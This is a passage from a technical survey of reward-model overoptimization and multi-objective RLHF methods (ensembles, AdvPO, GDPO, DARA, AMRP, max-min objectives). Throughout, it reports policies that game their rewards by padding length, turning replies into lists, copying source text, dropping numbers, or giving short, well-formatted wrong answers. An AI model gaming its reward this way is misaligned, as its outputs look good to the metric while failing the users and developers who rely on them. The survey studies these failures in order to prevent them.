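| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
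| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Varying the pretraining seed roughly doubled the benefit of the ensemble for summaries. The advantage was smaller for assistant replies, and with a second evaluator, there was no significant difference between ensembles that varied the pretraining seed and those that didn't.

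The minimum rule also trailed the mean for assistant replies, in this case at every model size. The minimum of five separately pretrained 3-billion-parameter reward models had a win rate of 79.2 percent, compared with 81.6 percent for their mean. When the ensemble used the smallest models and varied only the fine-tuning seed, the minimum had a win rate of 72.5 percent, no better than a single model.

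Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from the reference policy than best-of-n did. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of the KL coefficient β. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for assistant replies from policies trained against the 220-million-parameter reward models.

| β | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
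|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The penalty weakens down each column. With a single model, quality was already falling at β = 0.05. The separately pretrained ensemble reached a higher peak and allowed more optimization before its score also fell. With larger reward models, the scores of the separately pretrained ensembles did not fall at any penalty tested.

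Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. It might be cheaper to diversify the ensemble by building its reward models on pretrained models from several companies, which differ in training text and architecture as well as random seed. The reward models' scores would need a common zero and a common scale before they could be combined. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test such an ensemble.

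### Exploits that the ensembles missed

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies had learned to write. They found five exploits that even an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models failed to prevent. This ensemble averaged the scores of 770-million-parameter models.

- Assistant replies turned into lists. In the preference data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After training, the share was roughly 50 percent for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
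- Reddit summaries doubled in length. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- The longest stretch of text that a Reddit summary shared with its source also doubled. The data showed only a slight preference for copying.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- The same news summaries lost their numbers, and with them much of their specific content.

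These exploits probably have different causes. The length and copying exploits exaggerate a weak tendency in the human labels. The lists are harder to explain, because the labelers had chosen and rejected lists equally often. The reward models may have scored the news summaries correctly, since a summary that leaves out the numbers cannot get them wrong. The summaries may really have become more factually consistent but less informative, and no ensemble of factuality models could have prevented that loss of information. Consistent with this, ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference.

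### Why the members extrapolate alike

Reward models can agree with one another and still be wrong. For example, let L be the length of a summary as a multiple of the typical length. Suppose the preference data cover lengths from 0.5 to 1.5, and people usually prefer the longer summary within that range. True quality falls beyond 1.5, but no pair in the data shows this. Five reward models fit the data with straight lines, each scoring a summary as L times its own slope. The slopes are 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10.

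Suppose every reward model in an ensemble scores summaries in proportion to their length, L, measured in multiples of the typical length, and a summary three times the typical length gets scores from 2.7 to 3.3. The mean is 3.0, WCO gives 2.7, and UWO with λ = 0.5 gives 2.98. All three rate it above a summary of typical length, which scores about 1. The models' scores spread further apart as L grows, but far too slowly to stop UWO from rewarding extra length. UWO equals L − 0.0025L², which keeps rising until the summary is 200 times the typical length.

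According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward function from wrong ones that fit equally well. Reward models often rely on shallow features such as keywords, flattery or length. On responses unlike the training data, a model's score depends on its architecture, its pretraining and whichever pattern was easiest to learn. The members of an ensemble have most of these in common. Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a small change would reverse the predicted preference, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy to those distant responses.

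Biased labels cause a different kind of shared error. If labelers consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, all five models will learn that preference, even where training data is plentiful. Collecting more labels from the same people will make the models agree more closely but not make them more accurate.

### Why an earlier experiment looked better

Coste and colleagues had found that conservative ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization, with the help of a small KL penalty when using PPO. The design of the experiment probably explains the better result. Diversity among the reward models cannot explain it, because the five models differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

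Like any gold-model experiment, this one treated the gold model's biases as correct. The only label errors were random flips, which do not favor lists or long answers and so give the reward models no shared feature to overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, which can contain consistent biases.

The two groups also measured optimization differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the score and the KL divergence throughout a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence and compared the finished policies. They argue that a policy partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, in which case it has had less opportunity to exploit the reward model.

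The amount of overoptimization measured also depended on the evaluator. The larger reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues used was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors. They therefore also had PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen these data, compare responses. In PaLM 2's comparisons, overoptimization was greater, and win rates fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy.

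An evaluator that shares the error b will overrate a flawed policy, just as the ensemble does. Holding back half of the preference data for the evaluator does not fully solve this. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained one reward model on each half of their data, then used one to train a policy and the other to measure it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both models came from the same pretraining, so Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this gap understated the problem. A language model judge is more independent, but it can have its own biases. If it also scores lists too highly, it will overrate a policy that has learned to produce them.

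### Cheaper ensembles

Several methods are designed to keep the benefits of an ensemble without training and running five complete reward models. The members share more of their weights, which saves memory or time but tends to make their errors more alike.

The simplest design has one language model and several output layers, called heads. The language model F turns a prompt x and response y into a list of numbers, from which each head Hᵢ computes a score rᵢ = Hᵢ(F(x, y)). In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter model and used the lowest score. The policy was the same size, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored its outputs. Ordinary PPO overoptimized, while the three-headed model did about as well as three complete reward models. It also needed only one pass over the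 training data, while each complete model needed three.

The weakness of this design is that all the heads depend on the shared model F. If F produces the same numbers for an honest answer and a clever imitation of one, each head gives both answers the same score, and no rule for combining the heads can separate them. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge an earlier finding that, in summarization, the uncertainty from a shared model with separate heads was only weakly related to actual error. They suspect that the result depends on the task.

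Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows the members to differ inside the language model as well. It freezes the original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to give W + BA. Each member needs only its own B and A, which often have less than 1 percent as many parameters as the original model. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that random initialization alone did not make such members differ enough to give good uncertainty estimates. They therefore stacked the A matrices of all members and added a term to the training objective that favors a high ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

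The ratio measures how much the members differ. For example, suppose two members have A matrices with one row each. If both rows are (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 1, and the ratio is 2/√2, or about 1.41. The policy's reward is the mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation, measured relative to its running average.

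Zhai and colleagues tested the method with policies of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters and reported that the uncertainty penalty was key to reducing overoptimization. But their diversity term only makes the ensemble members more likely to make different errors. It doesn't guarantee this because it acts on weights, and two members with very different weights can still both overrate long answers.

Averaging weights goes further and leaves only one model to run. In 2024, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues proposed weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which fine-tune several reward models under different conditions and then average their parameters. The result is close to the mean rule if the members are similar. Let θ be the average of the weights and θ + δᵢ the weights of member i, so that the differences δᵢ sum to zero. To first order, each member's score is

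r(θ + δᵢ) ≈ r(θ) + ∇r(θ) · δᵢ

The last term cancels when we average over the members, leaving r(θ), the score of the averaged model. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages the weights of policies, describes weight averaging as reducing variance and making performance more stable. That would reduce the individual errors eᵢ but leave b in place. The averaged model also returns a single score, which doesn't show whether the original members disagreed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from the literature that ensembles and weight averaging both improve robustness on unfamiliar data, but that exploitable blind spots remain.

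In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the diversity inside one network by copying the feed-forward layers of a language model into eight "experts". One expert processes every token (a word or part of a word) with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a learned router divides the remaining weight among a few of the other seven. After training on preference pairs, they average the experts back into a single ordinary layer, using 1,000 pairs to set the weights of the seven. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, training took about two hours, compared with one hour for a standard reward model and four hours for an ensemble of four. The finished model ran as fast as a standard one, while the ensemble took four times as long to run.

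With a standard reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, it also fell after its peak but ended well above the score with the standard model. The merged model whose router had used six experts per token generally produced a higher gold score than WARM or an ensemble under any of the three rules. In direct comparisons of responses, the policy trained with this six-expert version beat the one trained on the ensemble mean 22.0 to 17.6 percent, with the rest tied. The policy trained with the four-expert version lost to the ensemble-mean policy, 11.8 to 17.1 percent.

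These results provide little evidence about strong reward models. The standard 1.1-billion-parameter model chose the preferred helpful answer only 44.6 percent of the time, which is worse than chance and left much room for improvement. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it would tend to miss any bias in those data. Merging the reward models also removes any disagreement that could reveal a shared error.

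### Measuring distance from the training data

An alternative to comparing reward models is to ask how far a response lies from anything in the preference data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a single reward model. Its last layer represents a prompt and response as a vector e, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, φ · e. Their uncertainty estimate is

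U = b₀ √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = cI + Σ eⱼ eⱼᵀ

The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, and c is a small constant. The factor b₀ sets the width of the confidence interval. M is large along directions that occur often in the data, so the uncertainty along them is small.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for ordinary content and one for excessive length, and M is diagonal with entries 1,000 and 10. With b₀ = 1, an ordinary answer e = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/1,000), or 0.03. An overlong answer e = (1, 3) has an uncertainty of √(1/1,000 + 9/10), or 0.95. The overlong answer would have this uncertainty even if every reward model in an ensemble gave it the same score of 2.0.

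The researchers' training method, AdvPO, searches for the weights φ within the confidence region that are worst for the policy as a whole, rather than subtracting U from each reward. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of acceptable reference responses. The lowest possible value of φ · g is its estimated value minus a penalty of b₀ √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g). The penalty depends only on the average shift, so equal departures from the references in opposite directions cancel out. An exploit such as excessive length moves many responses in the same direction, and those shifts add up.

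This is the only method discussed here with a signal that could detect an error shared by every member of an ensemble. That is an inference from the formula, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it on known shared errors. The method should work best for responses unlike any in the data. It would be less useful against the lists, which already made up 8 percent of the preference data and so were not unusual. It does not protect against biased labels, because a bias found throughout the data makes the estimate more confident. The method also depends on an embedding that separates exploits from good answers, and it penalizes good answers that are novel.

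In tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the uncertainty rose with the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. Disagreement among 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with that gap on Reddit summaries, whether the ensemble had three models or five. Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labelers compare the resulting policies. AdvPO beat a policy trained on LoRA ensembles by 84 to 16 percent on summaries and 65.5 to 19 percent on assistant replies.

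Some of that advantage came from the reference responses. On summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 75 to 18 percent, but its lead shrank to 55 to 39 percent when PPO used the same references. A better test of the uncertainty estimate is to subtract it from each reward, as ensemble methods do with disagreement. The resulting policy beat one based on the three-model ensemble by 64 to 26 percent on summaries and 39.5 to 31 percent on replies. However, the single reward model in this comparison was more than twice as large as each member of the ensemble.

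### Testing for shared errors directly

Tests with newer models do not necessarily address shared errors. Banerjee and colleagues also trained a Mistral-7B policy on scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model released in late 2024. Gemini gave each response a range of plausible scores, and the researchers drew the training reward at random from that range. Adjusting the KL penalty for uncertainty reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the reference policy from 36 to 7 percent. But the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of the same range, so the training rewards matched it on average and a bias in Gemini's judgments could not affect the result.

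A direct test needs examples with known right answers. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on a benchmark that pairs a good response with one containing an exploit, and measures how often each model scores the good one higher. It also uses the pairs a model ranks wrongly to estimate a "hacking direction" for editing that model's output layer.

A developer could apply the same test to an ensemble and count the pairs on which all the members fail. If each of five models failed on 20 percent of the pairs and their errors were independent, all five would fail on only 0.03 percent. If all five failed on 15 percent, most of their errors would be shared, and neither WCO nor a larger λ would help. The developer would instead need new preference data that cover the exploit, or a separate reward for the quality that the exploit damages.

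Such a benchmark contains only the exploits that its creators thought of. Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits by reading the outputs and tracking simple statistics during training: length, the share of outputs formatted as lists, the amount of copied text and the share of numbers. Comparing these with the same statistics in the preference data takes almost no effort. A rise in lists from 8 to 50 percent of outputs is obvious when plotted, even if every reward model gives those outputs high scores.

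## Training on a weighted sum of objectives

The most common way to train a language model for several qualities is to add their rewards. A developer scores each response on every objective, brings the scores to a similar scale, multiplies each by a weight, and trains the policy on the total:

R(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

Training on a weighted sum of objectives is called linear scalarization. The sum is a single number, so PPO and GRPO work as usual. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call the procedure multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Repeating the training with different weights gives a series of policies that approximates the Pareto front.

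With a KL penalty, the ideal policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(w₁ r₁ / β) · … · exp(w_K r_K / β)

Each reward multiplies the reference probabilities by its own factor, and wᵢ/β determines how strongly the policy optimizes reward i. Raising the weight on safety therefore also makes the policy optimize more strongly for any errors in the safety reward model.

Research groups published many such sums in 2025 and 2026. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from DeepSeek's recipe for math, which rewards correct answers and proper formatting, and adds a reward for staying within a length limit. For open-ended questions, it adds scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3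 and 3 to train models to call software tools.

With those two ranges, equal weights do not give the objectives equal influence, because a formatting error lowers the total by at most 1 point while wrong tool calls can lower it by 6. Learned rewards often have no fixed range, as *MetaAligner* (2024) notes for reward models trained on a widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For a given weight, an objective's influence depends on how much its scores vary among responses to the same prompt. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and safety scores 0.5, equal weights favor helpfulness four to one. The objectives don't need a common zero, because adding a constant to one of them changes the total for every response by the same amount.

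### The version without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy shows that if π is ideal for some reward, that reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so a developer can fit the policy directly with the Bradley-Terry loss.

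Zhou and colleagues extended this to weighted sums in multi-objective DPO (MODPO). Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and safety, with weights w_h and w_s. For a pair of responses, let D be log(π/π₀) for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one, and let S be the difference in their safety scores. An ideal policy satisfies

βD = w_h · (helpfulness gap) + w_s · S

Solving for the helpfulness gap and putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

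loss = −log σ((βD − w_s S) / w_h)

The developer first trains a safety reward model, then trains the policy on helpfulness pairs with this loss. Suppose response A is 0.3 points more helpful than response B but 2 points less safe. Labelers judging only helpfulness would prefer A 57 percent of the time. With both weights at 0.5 and β = 0.1, the average loss is lowest when (0.1D + 1)/0.5 = 0.3, or D = −8.5, where D is the change in the log odds of A against B. The odds of A against B therefore fall by a factor of about 4,900, even though most helpfulness labels favored A.

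Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF on 10,000 question-answer pairs labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Across six settings of the weights, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good overall, though RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Training one policy took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. MODPO also did better on long answers to factual questions, but the researchers scored those answers with the reward models used in training, so this test could not detect overoptimization. Developers using MODPO must still choose the weights, and the method does not correct any errors in the safety model.

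### Whether weighted sums miss balanced policies

A standard objection to weighted sums is that they can only find extreme solutions. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced response.

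The objection fails because a policy is a probability distribution over responses. A policy that gives the first response half the time and the second half the time gets an average reward of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.45, 0.45) on both objectives. More generally, if one policy gets average rewards a and another gets b, following the first with probability t and the second otherwise gets ta + (1 − t)b. The set of attainable average rewards therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it is convex. Every point on the Pareto front of a convex set maximizes some weighted sum with no negative weights. The KL penalty does not change this, because the divergence of a mixture is never more than the average divergence of its parts. A real network cannot represent every distribution exactly, so the result is only approximate for trained models.

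Average scores can still be the wrong goal, because every response from the mixed policy fails one objective completely. A user who sees only one response may prefer the one that scores 0.45 on both. Selecting that response requires a rule applied to each response separately, such as taking the lower of its two scores.

Choosing the weights is also difficult, even when averages are the right goal. The next table shows the ideal policy's average rewards if the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability.

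| Weights | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.67 and 0.31 | 1.00 and 0.00 |

With a weak KL penalty, changing the weights by 0.05 eliminates the second objective, because the Pareto front in this case is a straight line, along which one objective trades for the other at a constant rate. On a curved front, the balance between the objectives shifts gradually as the weights change. Developers rarely know the shape of the front in advance, so they have to train several policies to find it.

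### How GRPO's normalization loses information

The convexity argument concerns the best possible policy. Training may never reach it, partly because of how GRPO processes the sum.

Consider two objectives that each give a reward of 0 or 1, and groups of two responses. In one group, the first response meets neither objective and the second meets one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another, the first meets neither and the second meets both, so the totals are (0, 2). GRPO's normalization gives both groups advantages of (−1, +1), so the response that meets two objectives gets no larger advantage than the one that meets one. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 instead.) Responses that meet different objectives can also have the same total. If one response is correct but badly formatted and the other is well formatted but wrong, both total 1 and neither gets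 any advantage.

Liu and colleagues proposed group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), which normalizes each objective's rewards within the group before adding them. The first group still gets (−1, +1), but the second now gets (−2, +2). GDPO applies the weights to the normalized advantages, then rescales the totals across the batch. In their tool-calling test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a simpler change, keeping GRPO's sum but skipping the division by the standard deviation, never taught the model the output format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2 percent to 32.8 percent and correct formatting from 76.3 percent to 80.7 percent.

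On math problems, one reward was for correct answers and the other was for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.4 percent of problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, and 85.6 percent of its responses were too long. GRPO lowered accuracy to 50.2 percent and the share of overlong responses to 2.1 percent. GDPO lowered them to 53.1 percent and 0.2 percent.

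Later comparisons are less favorable to GDPO. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai et al., 2026) repeated the math training on three models but compared the policies at step 50, whereas the original runs lasted 500 steps. GRPO was more accurate on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, although GDPO produced fewer overlong responses. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested helpfulness and safety and found the two methods nearly level, with average scores of 5.11 and 5.17 for helpfulness and 6.41 and 6.44 for harmlessness. GDPO has still been used in other applications. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train models that search for information.

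GDPO also discards the size of the gap between responses on each objective. With raw scores, the response that is 0.3 points more helpful and 2 points less safe gets the higher total only if the safety weight is below about 0.13. In a group split evenly between the two responses, GDPO normalizes the scores on both objectives to ±1, so the less safe response gets the higher total whenever the safety weight is below 0.5. If two responses have safety scores of 0.50 and 0.51, normalization turns a difference that may be noise into a full-sized advantage. Rewards of 0 or 1 avoid both problems, and most of the tests used them. With learned reward models, weights chosen for raw scores may not have the same effect under GDPO.

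### Rewards that rarely distinguish between responses

Even with separate normalization, weights do not reliably set priorities among objectives. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. They attribute this to differences in difficulty, since a model learns the easier objective first under almost any weights. They had more success giving the length reward only to correct answers, which ranks correctness above length instead of weighting the two.

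Zheng and colleagues trace part of the uneven learning to how often each reward distinguishes between responses. A reward affects a GRPO or GDPO update only in groups where responses differ on it, which they call active groups. If a response earns a 0-or-1 reward with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses is active is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For G = 8, the probability that a group is active is 99 percent at p = 0.5 but only 8 percent at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. After normalization, the squared advantages in every active group sum to G − 1. The total over a batch, which Zheng and colleagues call advantage energy, is therefore proportional to the share of active groups.

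Their method, density-aware reward aggregation (DARA), multiplies each objective's normalized advantages by

√(highest share of active groups / this objective's share)

up to a maximum of 5. The square root is there because doubling a weight quadruples the energy. If correctness is active in 80 percent of groups and length in 5 percent, length gets a weight of √16 = 4. A symmetric version applies the weight to all advantages. An asymmetric version applies it only to positive ones, so that a correct but overlong response does not receive a larger penalty.

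DARA mainly speeds up learning. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its two versions reached 99 percent compliance with the length limit at steps 50 and 56, compared with step 142 for GDPO. But average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell from 64.7 percent before training to 58.3 percent at step 50 with the asymmetric version and 56.0 percent with the symmetric one. It was 57.5 percent with GDPO and 58.3 percent with GRPO. Every method reduced the accuracy of all three models, though many more of their responses were both correct and within the length limit.

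### Aggregation-induced reward hacking

Yuan and colleagues saw a larger drop in accuracy when they trained a model on math problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, while the average summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3. The sum rose because the format and length rewards together increased from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2.

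They call this aggregation-induced reward hacking, because each of the three rewards was valid on its own. The policy had learned to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers, which earn (0, 1, 1) for a total of 2. A correct answer that fails on format and length earns only 1. In the terms used earlier, training had sacrificed accuracy even though the reward measured it correctly.

A correct, formatted answer within the limit would have earned 3, so the shortcut was not optimal under these weights. The policy got stuck on the shortcut because correct answers became too rare to learn from. If all problems were equally difficult, the share of eight-response groups with both right and wrong answers would fall from 91 percent at an accuracy of 0.258 to 53 percent at 0.090. Some problems are much harder than others, so the real share was probably lower.

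Adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), their remedy, recalculates the weights during training. For each objective i, it keeps a running average μᵢ of the reward, its standard deviation σᵢ, and the latest change Δᵢ in the average. With softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth function that is always positive, it computes

Shortfall: softplus(k_s · (average of all μ − μᵢ))

Volatility: 1 + λ · σᵢ / μᵢ

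Lack of progress: softplus(−k_p · Δᵢ)

AMRP multiplies the three terms and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. The math runs used k_s = k_p = 5 and λ = 1. Suppose that no average is changing and each reward is pass or fail. At the point of collapse, with accuracy at 0.09 and format and length at about 0.94 each, the formula then gives a weight of roughly 2.87 to accuracy and 0.06 each to format and length. The shortcut of passing only on format and length would earn 0.13, while a correct answer that fails on both would earn 2.87.

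The three terms overlap more than their names suggest. For a reward of 0 or 1 with average p, σ/μ equals √((1 − p)/p), so the volatility term is largely another measure of a low score. The progress term has little effect, because a rise of 0.01 in the running average lowers it by only about 4 percent.

The results below are averages over three math benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method, and its results are for the version that favors whichever objective is improving most.

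| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| GRPO, double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| GRPO with DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| GRPO with AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP's accuracy was 23 points higher than that of equal weights but less than 5 points higher than the model's accuracy before training, because training with equal weights had lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Format and length compliance fell by about 24 points relative to equal weights, leaving AMRP with the lowest three-way average of any trained model in the table. However, its lowest score on any of the three objectives, 60.7, is higher than the other models' lowest scores. Whether AMRP did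 best therefore depends on how one combines the objectives, which the weights were supposed to determine.

Yuan and colleagues defend the lower compliance by arguing that hard problems need longer reasoning. This is plausible because the length reward starts to fall only at 2,800 tokens and generation stops at 3,000. A response cut off at that limit fails on length, and usually on format too because it never reaches its closing tags. This is still a trade of compliance for accuracy, though it may be a good one if accuracy is what matters.

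Much of the advantage also comes from a weak baseline. Switching from GRPO to GDPO recovered 15 points of accuracy without adaptive weights, and adding AMRP to GDPO brought only 4.7 more. The researchers tried a fixed weight that counted accuracy double, but AMRP reaches much higher weights. A heavier fixed weight might have achieved a similar trade-off. Each result in the table comes from a single training run, and changing one AMRP setting at a time moved average accuracy between 54.5 and 60.7 with no clear pattern. The default settings were the best of those tested. The AIME results come from only 30 distinct problems.

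### When adaptive weights protect an objective

Changing the weights can help every objective if training has become stuck at a policy that is worse than necessary on all of them. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions from supplied documents, AMRP raised average correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4 compared with equal weights. On math, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 2.7 points of accuracy and lost less than 1 point on format and length. (The Llama result may overstate the benefit, since the evaluation used the same automatic scorers as the training.)

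If the objectives really conflict, changing the weights only changes which objectives are sacrificed. AMRP favors the objective with the lowest score, so it tends to bring the scores closer together. On Qwen3-4B they ended at 60.7, 70.2 and 69.3. Equal scores are a sensible target only if 70 percent means the same thing on each objective, and being safe 70 percent of the time is not comparable to solving 70 percent of competition problems.

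Adaptive methods also differ in how they weight an objective that the policy almost always meets. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SA-MRPO, which multiplies each objective's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the objective's average reward as a fraction of the possible range. SA-MRPO therefore gives less weight to objectives that are nearly satisfied, while DARA gives them more because they are rarely active.

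Suppose a policy is accurate 20 percent of the time and safe 99 percent of the time. In one group of eight responses, two are accurate, and one of those two is the only unsafe response in the group. Normalizing the two rewards separately gives the unsafe response an advantage of +1.73 for accuracy and −2.65 for safety. The table shows its combined advantage before any rescaling across the batch, assuming that all prompts are equally difficult.

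| Method | Weight on accuracy | Weight on safety | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| DARA, symmetric | 1 | 3.3 | −7.0 |
| SA-MRPO with γ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | +1.4 |
| GDPO with AMRP | 1.96 | 0.04 | +3.3 |

SA-MRPO and AMRP would make the accurate but unsafe response more likely. Wang and colleagues derived the value of γ at which this reversal occurs, which is only about 0.1 here. The asymmetric version of DARA leaves negative advantages unchanged, so it gives the same −0.9 as equal weights. Under SA-MRPO or AMRP, the policy would start to regain safety only after unsafe responses had become common enough to raise safety's weight again.

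In experiments on math and coding, Wang and colleagues report that SA-MRPO usually improved correctness over GDPO while the easier objectives stayed near the levels they had already reached. They also state that the method does not require the policy to preserve those levels. That may be acceptable for formatting, where a small decline does little harm, but for safety the last 1 percent may be the most important.

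ORPG, the method of Fang and colleagues, gives the primary objective limited protection by adjusting the gradients, the directions in which each objective would change the model's parameters. If a secondary objective's gradient points against the primary one, ORPG removes the opposing part. For example, if the primary gradient is (1, 0) and the secondary gradient is (−1, 1), their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the primary objective. Removing the −1 gives a total of (1, 1), the same as doubling the primary objective's weight for that step. This guarantee covers only the immediate direction of the update on the sampled batch, before the KL penalty and the optimizer modify it. It also sets no minimum level for the primary objective. To hold safety at a chosen level, a developer needs a weight that rises whenever measured harm exceeds a limit, as a Lagrange multiplier does.

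## Scoring by the worst objective or by a priority order

Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety. Developers can limit this tradeoff by scoring a policy on its worst objective, or by ranking the objectives so that a lower-ranked one may improve only if the higher-ranked ones do not get worse.

The simplest worst-objective rule gives each response its lowest score:

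R(x, y) = the lowest of r₁(x, y), …, r_K(x, y)

Scoring by the worst objective picks the sound diet advice P (1.0, 1.0) over the dangerous advice Q (1.3, −1.0), because Q's reward cannot rise above −1.0 however helpful it is. WCO also takes the lowest score, but from several estimates of one quality. When those estimates differ, at least one model is wrong, whereas helpfulness and safety scores may differ even when both are accurate. A developer can combine the two rules by taking the lowest of five safety estimates as the safety score, and then the lower of safety and helpfulness as the reward.

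### Minimum of the averages

Several published methods apply the minimum to the policy's average rewards instead of to each response:

maximize (the lowest of E[r₁], …, E[r_K]) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Taking the minimum of the average scores can favor a different policy than taking the minimum for each response. Among the responses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) from the discussion of weighted sums, the minimum for each response favors (0.45, 0.45). The minimum of the averages favors alternating equally between the other two, which gives an average of 0.5 on each objective even though every response fails one of them. For safety, a developer would normally want the minimum for each response.

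The lowest of several average scores equals their weighted average when the weights are chosen to make it as low as possible, since those weights all go to the lowest score. *MPO* (2025) uses this to connect max-min training with weighted sums. A max-min policy is therefore also the best policy for some weighted sum, and the method in effect searches for those weights automatically.

The developer still has to choose the scales. If the only available responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best policy gives each half the time. If the developer doubles all scores on the second objective, the responses score (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the best policy gives the first response two-thirds of the time. Doubling an objective's scores would increase its influence in a weighted sum, but here it reduces that influence, because the higher scores overstate how well the policy serves the objective.

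### MaxMin-RLHF

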